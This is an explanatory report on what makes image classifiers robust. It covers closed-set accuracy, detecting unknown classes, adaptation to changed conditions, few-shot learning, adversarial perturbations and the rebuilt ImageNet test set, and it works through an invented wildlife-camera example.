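# What a robust machine learning system should be able to do: five properties, their conflicts, and the methods that serve them

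## The five properties and how each is measured

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The most familiar product is the classifier, which assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually judge a classifier by holding back some of their examples, running the program on them and counting the right answers. This test is reliable only if the inputs in use come from the same source as the training examples, and often they don't. The weather changes, a hospital buys a new scanner, an object appears that none of the labels describe, or someone tampers with the input.

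The word "robust" covers several abilities that researchers mostly test one at a time. This report considers five: labelling familiar things correctly, recognising that a thing is unfamiliar, adjusting to changed conditions, learning from few labelled examples, and still answering correctly when someone tampers with the input.

A wildlife camera in a nature reserve can serve as an example (the camera and all its numbers are invented). Rangers labelled thousands of its pictures with the names of twenty species, including fox, badger, roe deer and wild boar, and engineers trained a classifier on those pictures. The twenty species are the classifier's known classes. A raccoon dog, a sheep or a ranger's umbrella is not among the twenty, so it belongs to an unknown class.

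### Closed-set accuracy

Closed-set accuracy is the share of correct answers on test data drawn like the training data, with every class known in advance. The rangers set aside 1,000 labelled pictures before training. The classifier gets 900 of them right, so its closed-set accuracy is 90%. The set is "closed" because every picture in it shows one of the twenty animals, and the classifier can output only those twenty.

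Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call success on this kind of test necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that confuses badgers with foxes in ordinary light is unlikely to do better in fog, but a good score in ordinary light doesn't show how well a classifier will do in fog.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of animals. Suppose that 800 test pictures show common species and 200 show rare ones, and that the classifier gets 95% of the common ones and 70% of the rare ones right. It then gets 760 plus 140, or 900, of the 1,000 pictures right, an accuracy of 90%. If rare species become more numerous and make up half of the pictures, accuracy drops to 82.5%, even though the animals look the same and the classifier hasn't changed.

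### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Two other kinds of change need separate names, because they call for opposite reactions.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different from those in training, while the classes and their meaning stay the same. Fog, for example, changes the camera's images, but a badger in fog is still a badger. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines this formally. For an input $X$ with correct label $Y$, the distribution of inputs changes between training and test, $P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X)$, while the probability of each label given the input does not, $P^{tr}(Y|X) = P^{te}(Y|X)$.

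Under semantic shift, the inputs include classes that were absent from training, such as the raccoon dog. The classifier has no correct label to give, however clear the picture, so the best it can do is reject the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms in these senses, as does most work on detecting unknown inputs. However, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* applies "semantic shift" to a change in the relationship between input and label, which would also cover zoologists splitting one of the twenty species into two.

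### Unknown detection

Unknown detection means recognising that an input belongs to no known class. Researchers also call it open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. The usual design adds a second step to an existing classifier. A scoring function $S(x)$ measures how unfamiliar a picture $x$ is, and the system rejects the picture if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. One simple score uses the classifier's probabilities. A picture counts as familiar if the top guess is "badger" at 97%, but as unfamiliar if the top guess is "badger" at 30%, with the rest spread over other species.

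The operator can change the threshold at any time, so researchers want a measure of the score that does not depend on it. The standard one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown picture gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Suppose three known pictures score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The unknown picture has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one unknown and one known picture, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

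Real detectors can perform little better than chance. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common detector would flag dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its internal representations of the two animals were similar.

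An operator eventually has to pick a threshold, and a second measure, the false-positive rate at a fixed acceptance rate, is more useful for that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the common version. The threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, and the measure is the percentage of unknown inputs that it also accepts, where lower is better.

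Readers comparing published figures should check which group counts as "positive". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for unknown detection, treats unknown inputs as the positive class. Taken literally, the false-positive rate at 95% is then the share of known inputs that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. This differs from the figure for the same detector when known inputs are the positive class. The AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as the direction of the score is also flipped.

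### What a threshold gains and loses

In the camera example, the rangers collect 200 pictures of unknown species in addition to the 1,000 pictures of known ones. Without a threshold, the classifier gives all 200 the names of known species, so every name is wrong. The engineers then choose a threshold that accepts 950 of the known pictures and rejects 120 of the unknown ones.

| Outcome | No threshold | With threshold |
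|---|---|---|
| Known species, right name | 900 | 880 |
| Known species, wrong name | 100 | 70 |
| Known species, rejected | 0 | 50 |
| Unknown species, given a known name | 200 | 80 |
| Unknown species, rejected | 0 | 120 |
| Correct outcomes out of 1,200 | 900 | 1,000 |

The change raises correct outcomes from 75% to about 83%, although it loses 20 right answers. It was clearly worth making, even though the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance sounds poor at 80 out of 200, or 40%.

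The total also understates the threshold's benefit. Of the 50 known pictures that the threshold rejects, 30 would have received a wrong name. The total counts those 30 as failures with or without the threshold, but a ranger who keeps a log of sightings would rather have a blank than a false entry. The threshold cuts the number of wrong names in the log from 300 to 150. This is the case for abstention, also called selective prediction, in which the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The drawback is that somebody has to look at 170 rejected pictures.

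Whether the threshold helps depends on how common unknown animals are, which neither the AUROC nor the false-positive rate reflects. This threshold catches 60% of the pictures of unknown animals and loses 20 correct answers per 1,000 pictures of known ones. With only 20 unknown pictures instead of 200, it would catch 12 and lose 20 correct answers, so correct outcomes would fall from 900 to 892. It breaks even at about 33 unknown pictures per 1,000 known. A reserve where unknown animals are rarer than that would get more correct outcomes without the threshold.

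### A badger in fog and a raccoon dog in clear light

The 1,200 pictures so far were all taken in ordinary conditions. Fog adds a new difficulty. The system should accept a badger in fog, since a correct name exists for it, and reject a raccoon dog in clear light, since none does. A score that measures only unfamiliarity can easily lead the system to do the opposite. Fog washes out edges and colours across the whole picture, whereas a raccoon dog in clear light shares most of its appearance with the training pictures, including four legs, grey fur, a dark mask and the same grass behind it.

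Researchers were slow to agree that this was a problem. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), earlier work either left covariate-shifted images out of the test or counted them as images to reject. Under the second rule, rejecting the foggy badger counts as correct. The paper proposed a "full-spectrum" test in which the foggy badger counts as a known animal and rejecting it is an error. Zhang and colleagues adopted the idea for their benchmark, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog, and found that it posed a serious challenge for all current methods. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports results on the full-spectrum test.

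*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms and looked separately at shifted pictures that the classifier labels correctly. When the detectors rejected a large share of unknown-class pictures, they also rejected a large share of these correctly labelled ones. Rejection might be justified for a badger in fog so thick that the classifier would get it wrong anyway, but such errors explain only some of the rejections of shifted pictures.

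*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) presents a detector that adjusts itself to changing conditions during use, and includes a test close to the fog case. When both the known and the unknown pictures were heavily corrupted, the AUROC was about 90%. When the known pictures were heavily corrupted and the unknown ones had only the lightest corruption, it fell to 0.29%, which is far worse than chance and means the detector ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The paper describes such a split as unlikely where all the pictures come from the same surroundings. That seems right for a single camera on a single morning, since fog would affect pictures of badgers and raccoon dogs alike, but it is less reassuring for a reserve that pools pictures from a foggy valley and a sunny ridge.

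### Adaptation under shift

After accepting the foggy badger, the classifier still has to identify it. Adaptation means changing a trained model to suit new conditions, with or without new labels. Test-time adaptation does this during use, from unlabelled inputs as they arrive.

Its basic measure is accuracy after the shift once the model has adapted, which is hard to interpret without two other figures, accuracy before the shift and accuracy after the shift but before adaptation. Suppose the rangers move the camera to a foggy moor with the same twenty species. Accuracy was 90% in the old reserve, falls to 63% on the moor, and rises to 81% once the engineers have adapted the model. Adaptation has recovered 18 of the 27 percentage points lost, and 9 remain.

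*Recent Trends in Machine Learning, Part 3* (National Academies, 2019) summarises a talk in which Judy Hoffman of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a real case. Her team had labels for digits photographed by Google Street View and wanted to read the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten ones. A model trained on the street pictures got 67% of the MNIST digits right. The team then altered the street pictures to look like MNIST, checked that the first, weak classifier still read each altered picture as the same digit, and trained the model so that its internal features for the two collections lined up. This raised accuracy to 90% without any MNIST labels.

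Some researchers reduce the comparison to one number. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score, which is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones. The camera scores 63/90, or 0.70, before adaptation and 0.90 after. The ratio is convenient, but a high score doesn't imply high accuracy. A classifier with 50% accuracy in clear weather and 48% in fog scores 0.96, even though it is less accurate than the adapted one in both conditions.

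How large a drop an operator can accept depends on the task. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that the tolerance should be much tighter for a system that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. In a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) asks assessors to set the permitted drop before testing. For networks that keep learning in use, the draft also requires an assessment on both the new data and the old. A model that has adjusted to the moor may have become worse at recognising a badger in sunshine, which testing on the moor alone would not show.

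### Learning from few labels

Hoffman's method needed no new labels because the ten digits stayed the same, but adding a new class does require them. If pine martens arrive and the rangers want to add them as a twenty-first species, somebody has to label marten pictures. Few-shot learning means learning a new class or task from a handful of labelled examples, usually starting from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on large, broad data. In active learning, the model selects which unlabelled examples a person should label, so that the rangers spend their time on the pictures likely to help most.

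Both are measured by accuracy per label, meaning the whole curve of accuracy against the number of labels. Researchers can compare how accurate each system is after 20 labels, or how many labels each needs to reach 85%. Suppose the camera recognises 60% of martens after 5 labelled pictures and 85% after 50. If another system reaches 85% with 20, it saves the ranger from labelling 30 pictures. Simply dividing accuracy by the number of labels would be misleading, because the camera would score 12 points per label after 5 pictures and only 1.7 after 50, even though it had become more accurate. For active learning, the natural comparison is with the same model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pictures.

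Two details can distort the curve. With only five examples, the result depends heavily on which five are chosen, so a careful experimenter repeats the test with different draws and reports the spread. The count also normally excludes any labels used in pretraining, which may number in the millions. That is fair from the ranger's point of view, since she didn't have to make them, but it means that "learned from five pictures" describes only the last step of a long training process.

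### Adversarial insensitivity

Some changes to an input, unlike fog, are deliberate. Suppose a developer hopes to build on the reserve and wants a low official badger count. He gains access to the image files and alters them too slightly for any ranger to notice, choosing each change so that the classifier outputs "fox". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the model answer wrongly. Adversarial insensitivity means keeping the right answer under every perturbation up to a stated size.

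Its measure is robust accuracy. For $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a size limit $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the answer stays correct for every permitted change $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows.

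The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. *A.I. Robustness*, a 2024 survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, lists the usual options. With $p = 0$, the size is the number of values that differ between the two pictures. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean distance between them, and with $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single value. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 with $p = \infty$ allows every value to change by up to 8 steps, while the same limit with $p = 0$ allows only eight values to change, each by any amount. A model that resists one of these attacks may fail under the other, so a robust accuracy means little without its $p$ and $\varepsilon$.

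Testers can't try every $\delta$ for a picture with a million pixels, so they run an attack, which is a search for a harmful change, and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. If the model classifies 900 of the camera's 1,000 pictures correctly before the attack, and the attack causes errors on 500 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 40%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified methods avoid this overestimate by proving that the answer stays the same for every input within a certain range.

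An unknown detector may not catch tampered, or adversarial, pictures. Terry Boult of the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, whose talk appears in the National Academies' *Recent Trends in Machine Learning, Parts 1 and 2* (2019), said that unknown detection deals with inputs far from the training examples, whereas an adversarial picture differs imperceptibly from one. His team's detector, OpenMax, flagged some adversarial pictures as unknown, but the team then built an attack that got past it by altering a picture until the network's internal features matched those of another picture.

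### Where such lists come from

Boult and Hoffman both spoke at a workshop in Berkeley on 12 December 2018. According to Casola and Ali (2019), in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the workshop and wanted help deciding which technologies the American intelligence agencies should invest in. The views in the proceedings are those of individual speakers and are not presented as a consensus.

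Boult described open-set recognition as a mixture of two very different problems, telling known classes apart and noticing novelty. Each has its own kind of error to keep in balance. When an audience member asked about the trade-off between generalising well and rejecting unknowns, he replied by asking how far is too far, and the same question applies to the foggy badger. He also left open whether one estimate of uncertainty could cover both unknown classes and adversarial changes.

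Hoffman started from deployment, imagining a camera pointed at a traffic intersection for years, where the task stays the same while the scene keeps changing. She said its model should generalise across settings, remember what it knew before, react to new situations, learn quickly from few examples, and do all this at scale. Unlike the five properties, her list includes memory and scale. It leaves out deliberate attack, which took up half of Boult's talk.

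For military use, *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best-paper award at a NATO symposium, ties robustness to the availability and integrity of a system. It predicts that accountability will become a requirement too, since commanders must be able to show why a system recommended an action. Researchers who build and test models divide the field differently. The developers of Plex, a family of large pretrained models, use three categories, while Michael Spratling divides up the test data.

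Sources define "robustness" differently. Tocchetti and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. Ben Braiek and Khomh use it to mean stable performance under a specified range of input changes, natural or hostile, and treat unknown detection as a separate, complementary requirement. The ISO draft puts handling adversarial changes under "in-domain" robustness, along with handling background noise in speech recognition. It puts handling Austrian German with a recogniser built for the German of Germany under "out-of-distribution" robustness. The draft lists unknown detection among "other considerations", as a way to decide when to hand control to a human operator.

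A buyer who reads that a wildlife camera is "robust" therefore can't tell whether it was tested in fog, against tampering, or both, and it may well not have been tested on a raccoon dog. To address this, the ISO draft requires whoever assesses a system to write down the domain it is meant for and the unusual circumstances under test.

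## The rebuilt ImageNet test set: what closed-set accuracy predicts

The wildlife camera's 90% came from pictures that its own rangers had set aside. Research groups usually share a public test set instead and measure new classifiers on it for years. ImageNet, the best known for photographs, covers 1,000 classes of object. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with tiny pictures in ten classes. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, and many worried that they had tuned their models to those particular test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets with the original procedures.

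### How the team rebuilt the test sets

For CIFAR-10, the team took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original pictures came from. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original dataset. The new test set had 2,000 pictures.

For ImageNet, the team downloaded pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures, including some ImageNet originals, and picked those that showed a named object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team then drew ten new pictures per class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed mislabeled pictures by hand.

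Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Their ranking hardly changed, as these six examples from ImageNet show. They range from the best networks of 2018 down to Fisher vectors, a method older than deep learning.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
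| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

### Why accuracy fell

Chance can't explain a drop of this size. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point either way.

Overuse of the old test set is a more serious candidate. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models, which come after the most tuning, should have improved much less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that overuse was an unlikely cause, but they left open the possibility that tuning might have inflated every model's score by roughly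 the same amount, which comparing models would not reveal.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder, and tests it with two more test sets drawn from the same Flickr pool. Average accuracy on the matched set had been 11.8 points below the original. It was only 3.2 points below on pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above on the ten most-picked pictures in each class. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures, so a change in how people filter the pictures can move accuracy by 14 points.

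The matched set should not have been harder, since its average selection frequency was 0.73, against 0.71 for the original pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the discrepancy to noise in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The Flickr pool held many poor pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs for quality, so a Flickr picture's high score was more often due to luck. The paper compares this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which leaves fair coins with the same record as two-headed ones.

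Engstrom and colleagues calculated how much this matters in a simplified model. In the model, $n$ workers rate each picture, and parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequency varies in the Flickr pool. A share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the rebuilt set then follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows the raw pool. With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, 29% of the set would follow the raw pool.

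They then showed each picture in both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set was harder to recognise. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from how the team that rebuilt the set selected its pictures.

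The classifiers are nonetheless weak on those pictures. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored each picture by how easily a model confuses its class with others, and found that shifted test sets contain more of the easily confused pictures. People cope better with pictures that are hard for models. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues, human accuracy was about the same on the original pictures and on the new ones that were hardest for the models.

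### Accuracy on the line

Harder pictures can also explain why the ranking survived. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of this, which they did not claim to be the true explanation. Each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and each picture a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

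$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Undoing $\Phi$ leaves a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill. This is true of both test sets, so the two transformed accuracies also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + v.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit transform, turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. If the two test sets differ only in average difficulty, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is negative for the harder set.

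Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines on other kinds of shifted data as well as rebuilt test sets. They trained many models on one source of data, measured each model's accuracy on a test set from that source and on a shifted one, applied the probit transform to both accuracies and fitted a straight line. They studied more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. The fit was nearly perfect for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 set ($R^2$ = 0.995, where 1 means every point lies on the line), for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog (0.990) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its position along the line but rarely moved it off the line.

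One of their tests resembles the rangers' problem. iWildCam is a collection of pictures from wildlife cameras around the world, and its shifted test set comes from cameras not used in training. Models that scored better at the old sites still tended to score better at new ones, but the fit was much looser than on CIFAR-10. The $R^2$ was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

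### Effective robustness, with numbers

The line makes it possible to separate two reasons why a classifier might do well after a shift. It may simply be a better classifier everywhere, or it may lose less than other classifiers of the same quality. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, named the second quantity effective robustness. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy before the shift and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy after, then

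$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the line's prediction. They fitted the line only to models without any special robustness training, and used the logit transform, a close relative of the probit.

In the invented camera example, suppose the engineers train forty ordinary classifiers, test each on labelled pictures from the old reserve and the foggy moor, and find a line with slope 1 and $v=-0.95$. Three of their classifiers, the third of which had special training against fog, compare as follows.

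| | Reserve accuracy | After probit | Minus 0.95 | Line's prediction for the moor | Measured on the moor | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 90% | 1.28 | 0.33 | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| Ordinary B | 95% | 1.64 | 0.69 | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Fog-trained C | 92% | 1.41 | 0.46 | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

B loses 19 points on the moor and A loses 27, even though both are exactly on the line. So a smaller drop doesn't prove special robustness. C has some special robustness, because it scores 6 points higher on the moor than the line predicts for a 92% classifier. But B still names more animals correctly there than C does, so a ranger who needs a classifier now should take B.

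Effective robustness can also rise while accuracy falls on both the original and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes a model's shifted accuracy. If the engineers made C from A, the method's relative robustness is 74 minus 63, or 11 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

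Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures. Eighty-six of the models had some explicit robustness treatment, such as training on distorted pictures. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, nearly all of these fell on or close to the line fitted to the ordinary models. Effective robustness on that set correlated only weakly with performance on artificially corrupted pictures (0.24) and hardly at all with resistance to adversarial perturbations (−0.05).

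Training on much more data helped in some cases. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and a group of networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. But another network, trained on 300 million pictures, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to determine effective robustness. Training on smaller random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

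Later models pretrained on images and text from the web lie further above the line. However, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that these large datasets may already contain the kinds of image that the tests treat as new.

### Spurious cues

The line has clear exceptions, several of which Miller and colleagues reported themselves. The pattern broke down on CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise and on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images whose shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

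A likely source of such failures is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label only in the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Very few of the men in it are blond, so a model trained to recognise blond hair typically learns to use the person's sex. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to spot collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who need it most.

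Closed-set accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the cue works on the test set too. *SpurBreast* (2025) shows the problem with real breast scans. When the scanner's magnet strength correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, models reached almost 100% accuracy on validation scans with the same correlation but about 50% on test scans. With weaker cues, such as the patient's ethnicity or menopause status, test accuracy stayed above 70%.

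More training data can reduce the harm. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used handwritten digits with misleading colours. Ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on the shifted test with 500 training examples and 90% with 2,000. Its gap to a model given the digits in grey shrank from 13 points to 3.

The line can even slope downwards when models rely on a strong cue that fails after the shift, because heavier reliance on the cue raises accuracy before the shift and lowers it afterwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such inverse patterns in several real datasets. They argue that earlier studies could have missed these patterns because they selected models in a biased way. If researchers plot only models tuned for the highest ordinary accuracy, the plot will include few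 models that have lower ordinary accuracy but do better after the shift.

Wrong labels may add to the problem, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines the pitfalls of noisy data under shift. A network can fit a photo of a badger mislabelled as a fox only by relying on some incidental detail, such as a twig in the corner. This may reduce accuracy only a little at the old site and more at a new one.

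### Are the benchmarks testing the wrong shifts?

Clean upward lines are surprisingly common if spurious cues are so harmful. Harmful cues may be rare in practice, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. Suppose most badger pictures in the old reserve show a fence post because the camera there stands by a fence. A classifier that relies on the post will still do well on pictures taken with a new lens at the same spot, because the post is still in them. Only a site where the post is missing, or stands behind the foxes, would expose the problem. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such cues, and show that the upward line disappears when those conditions are met. Most of the leading test sets they examined still have the line, so they argue that these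 sets can't be used to tell whether a method removes spurious cues.

This is a persuasive criticism of how researchers compare methods for removing cues. But the line still holds for the shifts where Miller and colleagues found it, and a ranger will encounter fog or a new lens in practice.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same lead author, is more troubling for anyone who relies on the line, because it finds failures inside test sets where the line looks clean. It identifies groups of shifted pictures on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. An MIT EECS news article about the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that chest X-ray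 models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions.

An average can hide this. Suppose 800 pictures from the moor include a fence post and 200 don't. One classifier gets 70% of the first group and 60% of the second right, for a total of 680. Another gets 80% and 40% right, for a total of 720. The second classifier is 4 points more accurate overall but 20 points less accurate on the pictures without a post. A search for such groups will find some by luck, so a group deserves more attention when it is large and its pictures share something recognisable. The paper reports that its own groups meet both conditions.

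### What a high score allows one to expect

Rangers choosing between classifiers with 90% and 95% accuracy have good reason to take the second, even if they expect fog. Under mild covariate shift, when the general appearance of the images changes but the useful features don't, the more accurate classifier has usually remained more accurate. The evidence covers thousands of models, although it is weaker for wildlife cameras at new sites than for rebuilt test sets. It concerns only known classes, so it doesn't show whether more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unknown ones.

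The rangers should not expect 95% on the moor, or any other particular figure. The line can't predict accuracy there until someone fits it to labelled pictures from the moor, and it is simpler to test the classifier on those pictures directly. Labelling 200 would do for a start, since an accuracy of 63% would then have a margin of about 7 points either way, narrow enough to tell a mild drop from a disastrous one. It would be sensible to include pictures without the old site's fences and feeding stations.

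When models might rely on a strong spurious cue, such as the scanner or hospital an image came from, even their ranking on the original test set is unreliable. The Camelyon17 models that all scored 95% differed by up to 45 points at the new hospital, and their original scores did not show which ones would fail.

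## Rejecting unseen classes: the Semantic Shift Benchmark and its rivals

A more accurate classifier might also be better at detecting that a raccoon dog is none of the twenty species it was trained on, but ordinary training only rewards choosing the right species among those twenty.

### Open-space risk

Suppose the rangers put scales on a woodland path and write a program that tells foxes from badgers by weight alone (the numbers are again invented). The foxes in its training data weigh 4 to 7 kg and the badgers 8 to 14 kg, so the program sets the boundary at 7.5 kg. When a 25 kg roe deer steps on the scales, the program labels it a badger. If the program's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, it also gives the deer a higher confidence score than any real badger. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes this fault in support vector machines,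 which separate classes with such a boundary.

In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues gave the danger a formal measure, open-space risk. Open space, $O$, is the region far from all known examples. For a known class $k$, let $A_k$ be the whole region to which the classifier gives that label, and let vertical bars stand for the size of a region. In the simplest case, the risk is

$$R_O=\frac{|A_k\cap O|}{|A_k|},$$

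the share of a class's territory that lies far from any example. For the scales, count everything above 15 kg as open space and stop at 500 kg. The label "badger" then covers 492.5 kg of the scale, of which 485 are open, so the risk is 0.98. A second boundary at 17 kg would cut it to 2/9.5, or 0.21. Scheirer and colleagues' first method, the 1-vs-set machine, works in much this way, by adding a second boundary parallel to the first.

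A program could reduce the risk to zero by accepting only animals of 10 to 11 kg, but it would miss most badgers. The method therefore minimises $R_O+\lambda_r R_\epsilon$, where $R_\epsilon$ is the error on the training examples and $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of that error. The formula doesn't determine where open space begins. Fifteen kilograms was a guess, and for photographs it isn't even obvious what to measure.

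### How detectors score a picture

Most detectors take a trained classifier and use the output of its last two layers. The second-to-last layer describes the picture with a long list of numbers, its features. The last layer turns these into one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

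A classifier with only four species might give a raccoon dog the logits 1 for fox, 4 for badger, −1 for roe deer and 0 for wild boar. The exponentials are 2.72, 54.60, 0.37 and 1.00, and they sum to 58.68.

- **Maximum softmax probability** is the highest of the probabilities, here 54.60/58.68, or 0.93.
- **Maximum logit** is the highest logit before the softmax, here 4.
- **Energy** uses all the logits, by taking the logarithm of the total. Here that is 4.07, although many papers flip the sign.

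In this form, all three scores measure familiarity, so the system rejects pictures with low scores. Suppose a real badger gets the logits 6, 9, 4 and 5, each 5 higher than the raccoon dog's. Its maximum softmax probability is again 0.93, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its maximum logit is 9 and its energy score is 9.07. A threshold of 6 on either of these two scores would separate the animals, but no threshold on the softmax probability could.

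Real networks often behave a little like this. In the talk summarised by the National Academies, Boult said that most unknown inputs produced features of smaller magnitude, which he considered natural for unfamiliar objects. Smaller features tend to produce smaller logits, and the softmax removes much of the information about magnitude.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those averages. A new picture with features $e(x)$ then gets the unfamiliarity score

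$$S(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

The matrix adjusts for how much each feature usually varies. If features vary independently, a deviation of 4 units adds 16 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when it is 4. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the most similar training pictures instead of to the averages, so it has to store the training pictures' features.

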